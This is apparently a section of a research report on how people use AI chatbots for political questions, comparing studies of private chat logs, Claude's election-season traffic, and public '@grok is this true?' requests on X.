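The heaviest third of users produce 84% of the conversations in this example. Even if the 310 lightest users talked only about politics, their conversations would make up just 1.2% of the total. The survey figure is therefore the better guide to how many voters a chatbot might inform or mislead.

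### What respondents forget, hide or don't notice

Some weaknesses of surveys can't be fixed with a larger sample. One is that people forget, as the British figures of 9% and 13% suggest. People may not remember a question they typed on a bus four weeks ago, and Pew's "ever" question has no time limit.

Another is social desirability, the tendency to give answers that make a good impression. The Reuters Institute warns of it, along with poor recall, in its figures on how often people click through from a chatbot to the original news story. People may overstate their use of chatbots to check whether a source is reliable, because that sounds responsible. They may prefer not to mention using one for company, or for help choosing a candidate, a use most people disapprove of. Most of Pew's respondents answered online, without an interviewer, which should make admissions easier. But Pew's response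 rate is 3%, counting everyone who declined to join its panel or later dropped out, and weighting can correct for age or education more easily than for willingness to talk about oneself.

The third problem is that people don't always know when they are using AI. In Pew's survey, 60% of adults said they read the AI summaries at the top of search results, more than the 49% who say they use a chatbot. Another 10% weren't sure whether they read them. According to the Reuters Institute, Google withholds its summaries for some breaking news but shows them for background questions related to the news. If the nephew had typed his question about the moon landing into Google and read the summary, he would have used a language model to check his uncle's claim, but he could still truthfully tell a survey that he doesn't use chatbots for news or politics. Change Research expects many more voters to see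 AI-written election information in search summaries than the 15% who plan to ask a chatbot for it.

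## Political questions in private conversations

Surveys show that people ask chatbots about politics, but not what they type. When Zhao and colleagues released WildChat, they wrote that a considerable portion of its prompts concerned politics, but they gave no count. Their example was a user who asked whether it was fair to call Barack Obama a fraud over his 2008 campaign promises. In July 2026, Zu counted the political messages across WildChat, LMSYS-Chat and ShareChat and found that fewer than one in ten were opinion or argument, as the Obama question arguably is.

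The count was meant to determine whether chatbots are becoming a new place to voice political opinions, as social networks are, or what Zu calls intermediaries, which help people understand policies, draft letters and cope with official documents. The paper's firm conclusion is that they are becoming intermediaries.

### How often politics comes up

Zu's definition of politics covers elections, parties, courts, war, immigration and taxes. It also covers practical dealings with the state, such as a complaint to a government office or a question about a benefit. It excludes fiction, role-play and office politics.

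| | WildChat | LMSYS-Chat | ShareChat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations that are political | 3.3% | 3.9% | 18.7% |
| Among conversations with one user message | 2.6% | 2.9% | 16.3% |
| Among conversations with eleven or more | 12.4% | 14.3% | 28.7% |
| User messages that are political | about 2.8% | about 2.7% | about 8.5% |

The last row is a calculation from Zu's counts of political messages and average conversation lengths. The share of conversations that include politics is nearly six times as high in ShareChat as in WildChat, but the share of messages about politics is only three times as high. ShareChat conversations are longer, averaging 4.6 user messages against 1.6, so each has more chances to include a political message, and one is enough for the conversation to be counted.

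The same counting rule could by itself produce much of the rise with length. The totals also don't support Zu's view that political questions need back-and-forth. About two thirds of WildChat's political conversations consist of one user message and one reply. The average political conversation has 1.4 political messages in WildChat and LMSYS-Chat, and 2.1 in ShareChat.

### How the definition moves the figure

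Zu puts the political share of North American WildChat conversations at 2.3%. In *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models*, Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) had GPT-5.4-mini classify 42,300 WildChat conversations from the United States to find real political prompts for comparing different models' answers. It marked 1,493 of them (3.5%) as political.

Their definition was narrower than Zu's. A conversation had to involve politics substantially, not just mention it in passing, and their list of subjects leaves out practical dealings with public agencies. This definition should have produced a lower share than Zu's.

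Alternate-history prompts explain part of the gap between 3.5% and 2.3%. The conversations analysed by Aldahoul and colleagues include 66 prompts for alternate histories about the Nazis, about 7% of the set, and Zu's instructions exclude alternate history. Removing such prompts would lower the 3.5% to about 3.3%, closing a fifth of the gap. The choice of conversations probably matters more. Zu's analysis of the 2024 election uses 112,497 American conversations from just twelve days, so the 42,300 can only be a small part of WildChat's American traffic, perhaps from another period. Zu's initial screen also probably missed tens of thousands of political messages, which would have lowered the 2.3%.

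Anthropic's figures for Claude differ by much more than this. *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) covers 250,000 conversations from one week in the autumn, and *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026) covers Election Day.

| Source | What counts | Share of US conversations |
|---|---|---|
| *Mapping America’s Political Conversations with Claude*, April–May | Politics and public record is the main subject | about 0.5% |
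| Anthropic, one week in autumn | The conversation touches on politics, policy or social issues | 5.75% |
| Anthropic, same week | It is specifically about elections or voting | 0.51% |
| Anthropic, same week | The user asks whom or what to vote for | about 0.01% |
| Anthropic, Election Day | The conversation touches on politics | about 10% |
| Anthropic, Election Day | It is specifically about elections or voting | more than 5% |

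The top two rows describe the same chatbot a few months apart, but their figures differ by a factor of more than ten. The spring data assign each conversation one subject, and geopolitics and news gathering are separate subjects. The autumn figure includes everyone who was following the news, researching policy for a course or using a government service. The approaching election must have added something, but the broader definition surely accounts for most of the difference. The 0.01% is uncertain because it represents at most 25 conversations.

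Between the autumn week and Election Day, the politics share rose by about four points and the elections share by at least as much. Other political use therefore stayed at around 5%, and the whole increase came from election-related use. Such a peak barely shows in a monthly average. For example, one day at 5% and 29 days at 0.5% average 0.65%.

Most of these users wanted information, such as how to register or where a candidate stood on an issue. Anthropic found that people were much more likely to ask for help weighing the options or choosing in judicial races and on ballot measures. Those contests get little press coverage, so voters have fewer other sources of help.

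### Subjects and tasks

Elections are a small part of the political conversations in Zu's data. In WildChat, policy and legislation accounts for about 18.7% of political conversations, and government services for about the same. Elections and voting account for 4.8%, or roughly one in 600 of all WildChat conversations. In a separate breakdown by type of government, the share for elections is between 2.1% and 3.4%, below 4.8% in every group, so the two calculations presumably use different subsets or labels. LMSYS-Chat leans more towards policy, parties and war, and ShareChat towards policy.

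Zu also sorted 248,935 political messages by task. The examples below are real messages from the paper, paraphrased.

| Task | Share of political messages | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Seeking information or explanation | 64.7% | A warning that France almost never enforces its orders to leave the country |
| Writing or editing | 13.0% | A request for a song about Native Americans during the European conquest |
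| Processing a document | 11.8% | A request to work through an interview about social problems in Thuringia |
| Opinion or argument | 9.4% | A remark that it is hard to call JD Vance far-right, "isn't it?" |
| Help with agencies or the law, party work, mobilisation and other | about 1% | A question about moving social insurance when the online transfer isn't available |

The message given as an example of information-seeking is not a question. Zu removed some words to protect privacy, and these may have included the request. But the message also reads like a user correcting the chatbot, which would make it an argument.

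The largest category depends on that boundary. On messages that the model and the human coders both considered political, they chose the same task only 64% of the time. If the human coders put about two thirds of messages under information, as the model did, then labeling every message as information would have matched their choices about as often. The shares for the smaller tasks could be off by several percentage points in either direction.

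Data from Claude show a similar pattern. Nearly half of the political conversations in *Mapping America’s Political Conversations with Claude* ended in an explanation and more than 20% in an analysis or summary, compared with under 20% and about 5% for other subjects. Requests about government filings were the exception, and about half of those led Claude to prepare a document or take some action. These labels describe what Claude produced, which makes arguments even harder to detect than task labels do. Someone who disputes a point about immigration and someone who asks a neutral question about it can both get an explanation.

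### Requests for political writing

Users who ask for an essay or a speech are the hardest to place between the two roles, because the service they want is often to have the chatbot argue for a position. Röttger, Hinck and colleagues (2025) examined such requests closely to build *IssueBench*, a test of whether models slant what they write. They wanted its prompts to resemble what people really type, so they took the opening prompts from five public collections, including WildChat and LMSYS-Chat, and narrowed them down.

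| Stage | Prompts left |
|---|---|
| Opening prompts in the five collections | 1.77 million |
| In English, without prompts about code and other plainly irrelevant ones | 408,100 |
| Political, according to GPT-4 | 32,100 |
| Political requests for help with writing, according to GPT-4 | 8,700 |
| Prompts that annotators could turn into templates | 5,362 |

To check GPT-4 at the third stage, two people read 1,000 of the filtered prompts. They found 75 that were political and, even with a written guideline, another 80 that were borderline. Counting the borderline cases would roughly double the political share.

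Two people also read 500 of the political prompts and classed 22.6% as requests for writing. GPT-4 put the share at 27%, slightly more than sampling error would explain, so it probably included some prompts that people would not. Both figures are well above Zu's 13.0%, but neither study need be wrong. Röttger and colleagues used only opening prompts, where people tend to set the task, while Zu also counted follow-up questions. Zu's separate categories for documents and persuasion could also have taken some of the requests that Röttger and colleagues counted as writing. For example, "Write three arguments against rent control" fits the written instructions for the argument and writing categories about equally well.

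The annotators then replaced the subject of each request with a blank, so a request for a cheerful poem about Donald Trump's indictment became a request for a poem about any issue. This left 3,916 different templates. The most common formats were academic, such as essays and papers, and creative, such as stories and scripts. Many of these requests look like homework or play. Like the song about Native Americans, they give little support to Zu's picture of political drafting, which centres on complaints, appeals and letters to officials. But the annotators discarded any prompt that named no specific issue, so they could easily have excluded a letter contesting a parking fine or a benefit decision.

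Röttger and colleagues identified the subjects by using software to group 19,600 of the political prompts into 396 clusters, 212 of which they kept as issues. They discarded 39 clusters as very toxic and 94, nearly a quarter of the total, as spam, meaning near-identical prompts from a single collection. Zu removed exact duplicates before counting, but this would not catch prompts from a user who changed a few words each time.

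Of the 212 issues, 15 are historical (such as the Yugoslav Wars), 14 concern digital technology, and 25 concern crime or hateful ideologies. Röttger and colleagues combined every issue with every template to make 2.49 million test prompts, so the test set can't show how often people ask about each issue.

When the prompt named an issue neutrally, at least half of GPT-4o-mini's texts took the same side on 111 of the 212 issues. A student who asks for an essay on one of these issues without specifying a position will probably get one that takes a side, and may hand it in.

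### Who states a position, and where

Zu also found that users revealed their own political position in 8.2% of political conversations in WildChat, 10.6% in LMSYS-Chat and 27.8% in ShareChat. These were 19,427 conversations, or about one in 220 of the full 4.30 million. A model placed each position on two scales from −2 (left) to +2 (right). In all three collections, the averages were slightly left on economic questions (around −0.25) and slightly right on social ones (0.10 to 0.39). These averages are weak evidence of the users' politics, because they are close to zero and rest on a model's reading of a few lines of text.

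The share of political conversations also varies by region. In WildChat, the only collection with location data, it is 5.8% in Sub-Saharan Africa, 4.7% in Latin America and the Caribbean, 4.0% in Eastern Europe and Central Asia and 2.3% in North America. The share is higher in authoritarian countries than in democratic ones (4.0% against 3.1%) and higher where governments restrict the internet (3.9% against 2.9%).

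Zu suggests that people may turn to chatbots where other political information is scarce, censored or distrusted. A plainer explanation, also in the paper, is that where few people use AI, those who do are likely to be more politically engaged or more skilled than average. Either would produce this pattern. The locations also come from internet addresses, which, as in the Australian sample, don't always show where people are. The donated Nigerian histories lend the African figure some support, because they were gathered in a completely different way and also had a large group of conversations about current affairs.

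### What changed when the 2024 election was called

Most of Zu's evidence describes ordinary days. To see how a major event affects political use, the paper turns to November 6, 2024, when the Associated Press, a news agency whose election calls other media rely on, declared that Donald Trump had won the presidency. It compares WildChat conversations from shortly before the call with those from shortly after, a method called regression discontinuity in time:

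1. Fit one trend line to the days before the call and another to the days after it, giving more weight to conversations close to the call.
2. Measure the gap between the two lines at the moment of the call.
3. Do the same for users outside the United States, who saw the same news but had not taken part in the election.

In symbols,

*Y* = α + τ*D* + β₁*r* + β₂*Dr* + ε

*Y* is the outcome, such as whether the user states a position. The time since the call is *r*, which is negative before it, and *D* is 0 before the call and 1 after. The two β terms let the trend differ before and after the call, and τ is the jump at the call. Reading τ as the effect of the call assumes that conversations would otherwise have changed smoothly. Zu chose the call over Election Day because nobody knew the result in advance, whereas everybody knew the date of the vote and interest had been building towards it.

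| Jump at the call | United States | Rest of the world |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations that are political | +3.9 points | +1.0 point |
| Political conversations in which the user takes a position | +8.5 points | +1.6 points |
| Political conversations with emotionally charged language | +6.4 points | −0.4 points |
| Emotional intensity of stated positions (scale of 0 to 3) | +0.55 | −0.01 |
| Distance of stated positions from the centre | +0.21 | −0.03 |

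Outside the United States, only the one-point rise in political conversations is distinguishable from zero. Zu concludes that the result drew attention everywhere but made only Americans more opinionated.

The jump in position-taking is similar across methods. It is between 7.7 and 8.2 points with a 7-day or 42-day window, and between 7.6 and 8.5 when Zu drops the one or two days nearest the election call. With Claude's labels instead of GPT-4.1-mini's, it is 9.2 points. It is also 8.5 points among political conversations that weren't about the election, so an increase in election prompts alone doesn't explain it. Fake cutoff dates in the preceding weeks produce little change. Moving the cutoff six hours earlier still gives 7.7 points, which suggests that election night mattered as much as the formal call, as Zu acknowledges.

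The rise in the amount of political talk is much less certain, and the paper is inconsistent about it. According to the introduction, the result didn't substantially increase how often Americans used AI for politics, but the estimated rise of 3.9 points is larger than the entire political share for North America. The estimate also depends on which model labels the conversations. In a check comparing labels, the rise is 3.72 points with GPT-4.1-mini, 0.24 with Claude, and 4.20 when both must agree.

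Claude's total includes the conversations that both models call political. Those rose by 4.20 points while the total rose by only 0.24, so the conversations that only Claude called political must have fallen by about 4 points at the same time. An election result is unlikely to have caused that drop. A batch of similar prompts that stopped reaching WildChat around then would explain it better, though Zu's tables don't identify these conversations.

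A change in who was using the site is the main threat to the other results too. Zu reports that the volume of American traffic didn't jump at the call, but the estimate is too imprecise to show this, with a 95% interval running from a fall of about 95% to a fourteenfold rise. Position-taking stays high when the days nearest the call are dropped, but that would fit a lasting change in the user base just as well as a lasting change of mood.

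The American estimates come from modest samples. The estimate for position-taking uses 4,197 political conversations over 18 days, and the estimates for intensity and distance from the centre use about 535 each. The standard errors apparently treat each conversation as independent, although a few angry people could have started many of them. The American and foreign jumps differ by 6.8 points, with an interval from roughly 1 to 12, so the difference is probably real but could be small.

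If the jump is real, the same people may have become more opinionated, or the site may have drawn opinionated people who would not otherwise have discussed politics there. The study can't distinguish these explanations because it compares groups of conversations and doesn't follow individuals. It also doesn't measure whether the chatbot's replies changed anyone's mind, and it covers only one election on one free website.

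### Intermediary or public square

Zu's main claim rests on the finding that information, writing and document processing make up 89.5% of political messages, while opinion, argument and mobilisation make up 9.7%. Political use still looks mostly practical without the paperwork that the broad definition includes. When Zu removed government services, document processing and help with agencies or the law, about 18% of the messages, the share of opinion, argument and mobilisation rose only to 11.6%.

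A better objection is that all writing counts as practical, including a partisan speech or a satirical song. If all of it counted as expression instead, the expressive share would be 22.7%. For that share to reach half, 42% of the messages classed as information would also have to actually be expression. That seems too high for private chats, so most political use probably still isn't voicing opinions.

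The other half of the claim, that chatbots act as intermediaries between citizens and the state, has weaker support. Explicit help with agencies or legal matters makes up less than 1% of political messages. Document processing makes up a much larger share, but the labels don't identify the user, who could be an immigrant trying to understand a letter, a paid translator working on a court ruling or a student summarising a policy paper. The data show more clearly that people use chatbots to look up information than to get advice.

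Zu's contrast with the public square relies on ShareChat, where 25.0% of political messages are opinion or argument. In WildChat the share is 4.2%, even counting mobilisation. Zu attributes the difference to ShareChat conversations being public, but people usually decide to share a conversation after it has ended, so most of these users were typing without an audience in mind. The gap may reflect which conversations people choose to publish, and Zu's adjustments for topic and length can't remove the effect of that choice. Applying the same codebook to social network posts would have been a more direct test.

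Fact-checking, which Zu counts as information-seeking, is the largest unknown. Someone who asks whether non-citizens can vote may be filling in a form, checking a rumour, or looking for evidence to use in an argument, and all three count as seeking information. The first is using an intermediary in Zu's sense, while the third is preparing for the public square, or at least for a family argument. Outsiders could measure part of this, because the conversations are public. Reading 1,000 randomly chosen messages from the roughly 161,000 under information would give the share that test a claim to within about three percentage points.

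## What people ask Grok in public threads on X

Fewer than one in ten political messages in the private conversations Zu studied voiced an opinion or made an argument. On X, people can tag @grok to bring the chatbot into an ongoing argument. Mei and colleagues counted about 21,000 such tags in a typical hour of autumn 2025.

The public setting changes what people ask. Most requests concern somebody else's post. *Asking Grok* (Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs, 2026) found that 79.8% of requests in spring 2025 were replies in existing threads. The post supplies the context, so "is this true?" is often enough. The asker also has an audience, including the author of the post, who can tag Grok in turn. Someone who asks Grok under an uncle's post whether NASA faked the moon landing has questioned him in front of his friends, whatever the answer, while someone who asks privately can drop the matter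 afterwards.

People can press a button on a post to open a private chat with Grok about it, so those who ask publicly either want others to see the request or don't mind if they do.

Grok also leaves many requests unanswered. It replied to about 62% of tags in Mei and colleagues' data. At busy times it now answers only paying subscribers (Wack and Warren, 2026, *Fact-check?*). All three large studies started from Grok's replies, so they leave out the unanswered requests. *@GROKSET* (Migliarini, Ercevik and colleagues, 2026) describes the third, a collection called GrokSet.

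| | Bobek and colleagues | Mei and colleagues | Migliarini and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Period in 2025 | March 7 to May 28 | August 15 to November 17 | March to early October |
| Size | 169,137 requests | 41,735 requests | 182,707 threads |
| Languages | All; 48.9% English | English only | All; mainly English |
| Labels | One purpose per request, any number of topics | Any number of purposes, one role | One subject cluster per thread |

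### Two lists of uses

Bobek and colleagues had a model sort each request into one of nine purposes. Mei and colleagues let their model give a request several labels, so their shares add up to more than 100%.

| What the user wants | Bobek and colleagues | Mei and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Information | 36.6% | 51.0% |
| An explanation, summary or translation of a particular post or video | 4.4% | No separate category |
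| A check on a claim | 17.8% | 21.7% |
| Support for the user's argument | Mostly in Debate | 18.9% |
| A debate | 12.5% | 13.5%, only for debates with Grok |
| An opinion, advice or a prediction | Partly in Debate | 12.8% |
| A joke | 9.9% | No separate category |
| Creative work, or analysis of images and video | Image Generation, for making pictures | 12.4% |
| Casual chat | Casual Chat | No separate category |
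| To criticise Grok | Harassment (0.4%) covers only abuse | 7.9% |

Casual Chat, Image Generation and Other make up the remaining 18.4% in Bobek and colleagues' list. Mei and colleagues have further categories for praise (3.9%) and for questions about Grok itself or about X and its users.

The counting rule could explain the whole gap in information requests. Of the requests that Mei and colleagues labelled as information-seeking, 16% were also labelled as fact-checks, 15% as seeking support for an argument, 9% as creative and 6% as asking for an opinion. If their model had been allowed only one label per request, the share of information-seeking requests could have been as low as about 28% instead of 51%, and the share of fact-checks as low as about 13.5% instead of 21.7%. Bobek and colleagues' figures lie within both ranges, so the two studies are no evidence that people checked claims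 more often in autumn than in spring.

The close match on debate, by contrast, is a coincidence. Bobek and colleagues' examples of Debate include "What do you think about this?" and a question about whether Messi or Ronaldo is the better footballer. Mei and colleagues would code both as requests for an opinion, because their "Debate with Grok" category requires the user to challenge Grok. Bobek and colleagues would probably code Mei and colleagues' example of argument support, "Tell them this is wrong", as Debate.

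Bobek and colleagues' broader category should therefore have produced a much larger share. Mei and colleagues found that users sought Grok's support or argued against it in 31.6% of exchanges, even when their model could assign only one role to each exchange. Their model was also given more context. It had both the post that opened the thread and the post the user was answering, while Bobek and colleagues' model had only one earlier post, the opening one where available. Suppose two people are arguing in the comments under a news story, and one asks Grok how many people a policy affected. A model given the story but not the opponent's comment will probably label this a request for information.

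The first months after launch may also have attracted more people just trying Grok out, and Bobek and colleagues included other languages. Separating these explanations would require running one study's instructions on the other's data. Small differences between the lists mean little anyway, because the labels are rough. When two research assistants labelled the purpose of 500 of Bobek and colleagues' requests, their agreement had a kappa of 0.673.

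### From the opening post to the depths of a thread

Mei and colleagues also compared requests by where in a thread the user tagged Grok.

| Where the user tags Grok | Share of requests | Information | Fact-checking | Argument support | Debate with Grok | Opinion and advice | Creative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| In the opening post | 6.4% | 42.1% | 11.2% | 11.1% | 2.0% | 23.4% | 25.6% |
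| In a direct reply to it | 36.7% | 67.4% | 27.9% | 10.6% | 0.3% | 11.8% | 12.6% |
| In a reply to one of those replies | 7.4% | 57.1% | 27.2% | 22.6% | 5.6% | 12.1% | 9.8% |
| Deeper in the thread | 49.6% | 39.1% | 17.6% | 25.4% | 25.9% | 12.2% | 11.0% |

Debate with Grok is concentrated deep in threads, partly because users can't dispute an answer until Grok has given one. This is a weaker explanation for why requests for support in an argument more than double between direct replies and the deepest ones. Deep in a thread, people are usually answering each other rather than the original post.

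In Mei and colleagues' figures, fact-checking is most common in direct replies, where people react to a post they have just read, and falls by about ten points further down the thread. They write that it is more common deep in threads, but this holds only in comparison with opening posts.

### The ten roles

Besides the request, Mei and colleagues labelled the role that each user gave Grok.

| Role | Share | Example from their data |
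|---|---|---|
| Oracle | 34.6% | Asking why the polar ice caps haven't melted |
| Advocate | 19.4% | Asking Grok to confirm the user's side of a dispute |
| Adversary | 12.2% | Trying to correct a bias in Grok's answer |
| Truth Arbiter | 11.2% | Asking whether the rumour that Donald Trump had died was true |
| Creative Partner | 7.4% | Writing a code in emojis for Grok to solve |
| Platform Guardian | 5.3% | Praising Grok for correcting a conspiracy theory |
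| Stooge | 5.0% | Accusing Grok of obeying Elon Musk, or the mainstream media |
| Platform Insider | 3.0% | Asking whether three accounts that use the same odd words are bots |
| Research Subject | 1.4% | Asking Grok whether it is conscious |
| Advisor | 0.6% | Asking whether it is all right to date a co-worker |

The Truth Arbiter, Advocate and Adversary roles all involve a disputed claim and together account for 42.8% of exchanges. Users who treat Grok as a Truth Arbiter often ask about a public figure's statement or a picture that may be AI-generated. Some of these exchanges concern sports rumours, but many concern race, immigration or women, including whether women have contributed to scientific progress.

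Users who want an Advocate often open with phrases such as "am I not right that", which announce the answer they expect.

Users treat Grok as an Adversary in three situations. Some argue with both Grok and their opponent after Grok sides with the opponent. Others challenge it as biased or out of date, which sometimes leads it to look up newer information. Less often, users want a civil opponent to test their views against. Mei and colleagues saw little flattery in these debates. Grok often defended its answers, but it apologised and changed its position when it acknowledged a mistake.

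The mix of roles also varies with who is asking. Mei and colleagues grouped users by their profile descriptions and found that Grok was an Advocate in 31.4% of exchanges with users whose profiles centred on political identity, but in only 7.5% of exchanges with cryptocurrency enthusiasts, who mostly wanted an Oracle.

Mei and colleagues contrast their 42.8% figure with studies of private chats, where people mainly want information, teaching or help with writing. The difference is probably real, since only public threads contain opponents, but its size is unknown because the studies of private chats didn't label these roles.

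### How users build an argument with Grok

The simplest way to use Grok in an argument is to ask it to agree. Other users make their case through a series of requests. One asked Grok to explain the saying "birds of a feather flock together", then asked why it applied to people named in the birthday book of Jeffrey Epstein, the late financier and sex offender. Another repeatedly asked for ten more names of anti-vaccine campaigners who had died of Covid-19, using Grok's lists as the argument. Some users give Grok a link to read before asking for its view, or quote one of its old answers instead of asking again.

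A thread in GrokSet, about court records from the Epstein case, shows the process step by step:

1. A user who blames judges appointed by Democrats for keeping the records sealed asks Grok which judges refused to release them and who appointed those judges.
2. Grok names two federal judges in New York, one appointed by Barack Obama and one by Bill Clinton, and mentions a refusal in Florida without naming the judge.
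3. The user names the Florida judge and points out that Obama appointed her too. Grok confirms this.
4. A second user asks whether the Republican-controlled Congress could release the files. Grok answers that a House committee has already released some documents, but that sealed grand jury transcripts need a court's approval.

The first user never asks Grok for an opinion, and persuades mostly by asking who appointed the judges instead of why they refused. Grok mentions the legal reason, grand jury secrecy, only in the third step. The second user then changes the argument by asking a different question, which could not happen in a private chat. Bobek and colleagues' scheme would probably label the opening request as information, and Mei and colleagues' as both information and argument support.

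Opponents in an argument can also each ask Grok questions that suit their own case. In another GrokSet thread, one user asks it to count the scientific flaws in the Quran. His opponent later asks for its honest opinion of a picture of a Hindu ritual, and Grok answers that the ritual seems symbolic and not scientific.

In *'Grok, is this true?'*, Paisana, Couraceiro and colleagues (2026) coded 525 posts that tagged Grok in replies to Portuguese parties and their leaders before the May 2025 election. They found few genuine attempts to check facts and concluded that people used Grok mainly as a rhetorical device to gain visibility. Two of the four patterns they describe are having Grok validate an opinion and having it argue on the user's behalf. However, nearly half of the posts had no clear tone or intention. All the posts were also replies to politicians, where people are more likely to be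 performing for an audience than in replies to non-political posts.

One attraction of arguing through Grok may be that people are less hostile to it. *Using Grok to Avoid Personal Attacks While Correcting Misinformation on X* (Caramancion, 2026) compares 100 replies correcting misinformation, half written by people themselves and half made through Grok. Within 24 hours, 72% of the corrections people wrote themselves had drawn at least one personal attack, and none of the Grok corrections had. With only 50 replies in each group, the true rate for Grok could still be several percent. The study also didn't assign corrections at random, so people may have used Grok in calmer threads. Grok's replies may also draw fewer attacks because few people see them.

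### Jokes, small talk and pictures

In Bobek and colleagues' data, almost one request in ten is for humour, such as asking Grok to roast the user based on their old posts. Others are casual chat, such as asking what Grok would name a dog. The median request for humour comes about 16 minutes after the post it responds to, and the median request for casual chat after about 7 minutes, compared with 6 hours for a request to check a claim. Mei and colleagues have no category for humour or casual chat, so a request for a joke would mostly count as creative use and a question about Grok's favourite colour as a request for an opinion.

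Requests that look serious can be jokes. Wack and Warren collected 47,899 requests from early 2026 that used phrases such as "is this true". A model classified 24.4% of them as rhetorical or as not containing a real question. The share was about 14% among requests in threads whose opening post was still online. Requests under deleted posts are hard to classify because the post the user was reacting to is missing.

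Paisana and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Christopher and Pepe of reactions to a post in which Elon Musk linked Donald Trump to Epstein. About 20% of the requests to Grok in those reactions were trolling. One user replying to posts by California's governor about protests in Los Angeles asked Grok to describe the events in pirate-speak.

The three large studies end before a surge in requests to Grok for sexually suggestive or "nudifying" images. By early January 2026, people were making nearly 6,700 of these requests an hour, according to Common Sense Media (2026), a US non-profit that reviews media for families. That is about a third of the number of tags of all kinds that Mei and colleagues counted in a typical hour the previous autumn. In their data, only 0.1% of Grok's posts contained any media. Changing what Grok can produce can evidently alter the mix of requests within months.

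### What the threads are about

Politics was a topic in 38.0% of the exchanges Bobek and colleagues studied, and entertainment in 35.5%. Science and the economy each came up in just over a fifth, social issues in 15.6%, and crime, war and health in roughly a tenth each. An exchange could have several topics. Mei and colleagues put political subjects at 37%, but they used software to group the posts that opened the threads, and it left nearly a quarter of them unsorted. A request to Grok can also differ in topic from the opening post, as when a user replies to a politician's post only to ask for the name of a song in the video.

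GrokSet shows more political use. Software sorted its threads into 1,112 subjects, and the ten largest included Nigerian politics, the war between Russia and Ukraine, relations between Turks and Kurds, vaccine safety and racial disparities. Migliarini and colleagues conclude that people use Grok mainly to judge polarising debates and "rarely ask neutral fact-seeking questions".

The subject clusters can't support that conclusion because they show what a thread is about, not what the user asked for. Both studies that labelled requests found that getting information was the most common purpose. The ten largest of the 1,112 subjects may also cover only a small part of the collection. Thousands of everyday questions could be spread across hundreds of small clusters, while one country's politics forms a single large one.

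Migliarini and colleagues acknowledge that the sample probably also favours busy threads. Grok's replies in GrokSet averaged 38.8 likes, about fifty times the 0.78 that Mei and colleagues measured. GrokSet is therefore better evidence of what the most visible arguments look like than of how often people have them.

### How often people ask, and how many read the answer

Bobek and colleagues found that 76.8% of the Grok users in their data made a single request, but the data include too small a share of all requests to support their conclusion that most people try Grok only once. The data contain about 85 requests an hour, while Mei and colleagues counted about 14,000 Grok replies in a typical hour that autumn. Even if Grok replied only a tenth as often in spring, the sample would include only about 6% of requests. If every user had made ten requests, about three quarters of the users in such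 a sample would still have appeared just once.

Users who appear more than once are probably regulars. They debated in 18.6% of their requests, compared with 10.3% for users who appear only once, and asked for verification less often (15.0% vs. 20.2%).

Very few people see a typical answer. In Mei and colleagues' data, half of Grok's replies had 20 or fewer views after 48 hours, and three quarters had no likes. Bobek and colleagues found a median of 44 views. The posts that started the threads in Mei and colleagues' data had a median of 39,304 views. Most people who tag Grok have few followers, and they do so a median of 7.8 hours after the thread began, when most of its readers have moved on. Grok's median response time in spring was under three minutes, but replying quickly does little to increase its views.

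Migliarini and colleagues estimate that Grok's replies also get about 8% fewer likes and 37.5% fewer replies than people's replies in the same thread. They suggest that people treat Grok as a tool rather than a member of the group. Answers to factual questions may also leave people less to reply to.

A user who tags Grok to win over a crowd will usually reach a couple of dozen people at most, possibly including the person they are arguing with. A few of Grok's replies reach many more people, which raises the average to 147 views per reply. During Mei and colleagues' study, Grok posted about 204,000 replies a day in English, so at that average they drew roughly 30 million views a day.

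## Requests to check whether a claim is true

In the six months after X let people tag Grok, the most common message to it was "@grok is this true?", according to Indicator, a publication that covers online deception. In *@Grok Is This True?*, Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2026) counted English-language requests of this kind from February to September 2025, including those sent to Perplexity, an AI search engine that people can also tag on X.

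### The count in 2025

The number of requests counted depends on which phrases the researchers search for. "Is this true" accounts for 447,083 posts, and including other ways of asking brought the earliest published total to almost 1.4 million. The February 2026 version of the paper by Renault and his co-authors gives 1,671,841. *Fact-checking using AI*, the retitled version from September 2026, gives 1,555,275. Wack and Warren, who report the newest figures, say Renault and his co-authors excluded roughly 5% of answers as humorous, which could explain most of the decrease.

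The 7.6% share of all interactions with the two bots comes from the earlier versions. It stayed the same while the count of requests rose by about a fifth, so either total interactions rose by the same proportion or one of the figures is out of date. The September count would be about 7.1% of February's total.

People mostly asked about politics, economics and current events. In Wack and Warren's sample from early 2026, 15% of the posts people asked about were on war and geopolitics, 15% on politics and government, and 8% on the economy. These figures are rough because Wack and Warren sorted the posts by keyword, and 41% matched no topic.

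Renault and colleagues also found that people who asked Grok were much more likely to be Republicans than Democrats, while the reverse was true of people who asked Perplexity. Both groups more often questioned posts by Republicans, possibly because Republicans write more of the political posts people see on X. But both bots were more likely to rate posts from Republican-leaning accounts as inaccurate, as professional fact-checkers and panels of ordinary people did in earlier studies.

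### Why the share is 7.6%, 17.8% or 21.7%

Two other studies of X found much larger shares of checking requests.

| | Renault and colleagues | Bobek and colleagues | Mei and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of requests | 7.6% | 17.8% | 21.7% |
| How they found checks | By the wording of the message | A model read the request and one earlier post | A model read the request and up to two earlier posts |
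| Labels | Check or not | One of nine purposes | Any of eleven categories |
| Language | English | All, about half English | English |
| Months in 2025 | February to September | March to May | August to November |
| Total | Interactions with Grok and Perplexity | Requests that Grok answered | Requests that Grok answered |

The studies' different time periods can't explain the gap. Renault and colleagues' data covers all of Bobek and colleagues' months and about half of Mei and colleagues', so if the shares differed only because of timing, the 7.6% would be near the other two. The number of labels allowed per request matters only to the difference between the two larger shares. With one label per request, Mei and colleagues' share could have been as low as 13.5%, still well above 7.6%.

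How a study finds requests probably matters most. Wack and Warren took a 10% sample of the replies that tagged Grok in January and February 2026 and contained "is this true", "is this correct", "fact-check this" or "factcheck this". They collected 47,899, which implies about 8,100 such replies a day in total. The previous autumn, Mei and colleagues had counted about 300,000 English-language posts a day that tagged Grok. If that number was similar in early 2026, fewer than 3% of posts tagging Grok contained one of the four phrases. Renault and colleagues used more phrases, but any list will miss some checks. A message such as "My uncle keeps saying NASA faked the moon landing. Did it?" contains none of the four. A model that reads the message can recognise it as a check, though it may also mislabel ordinary questions as checks.

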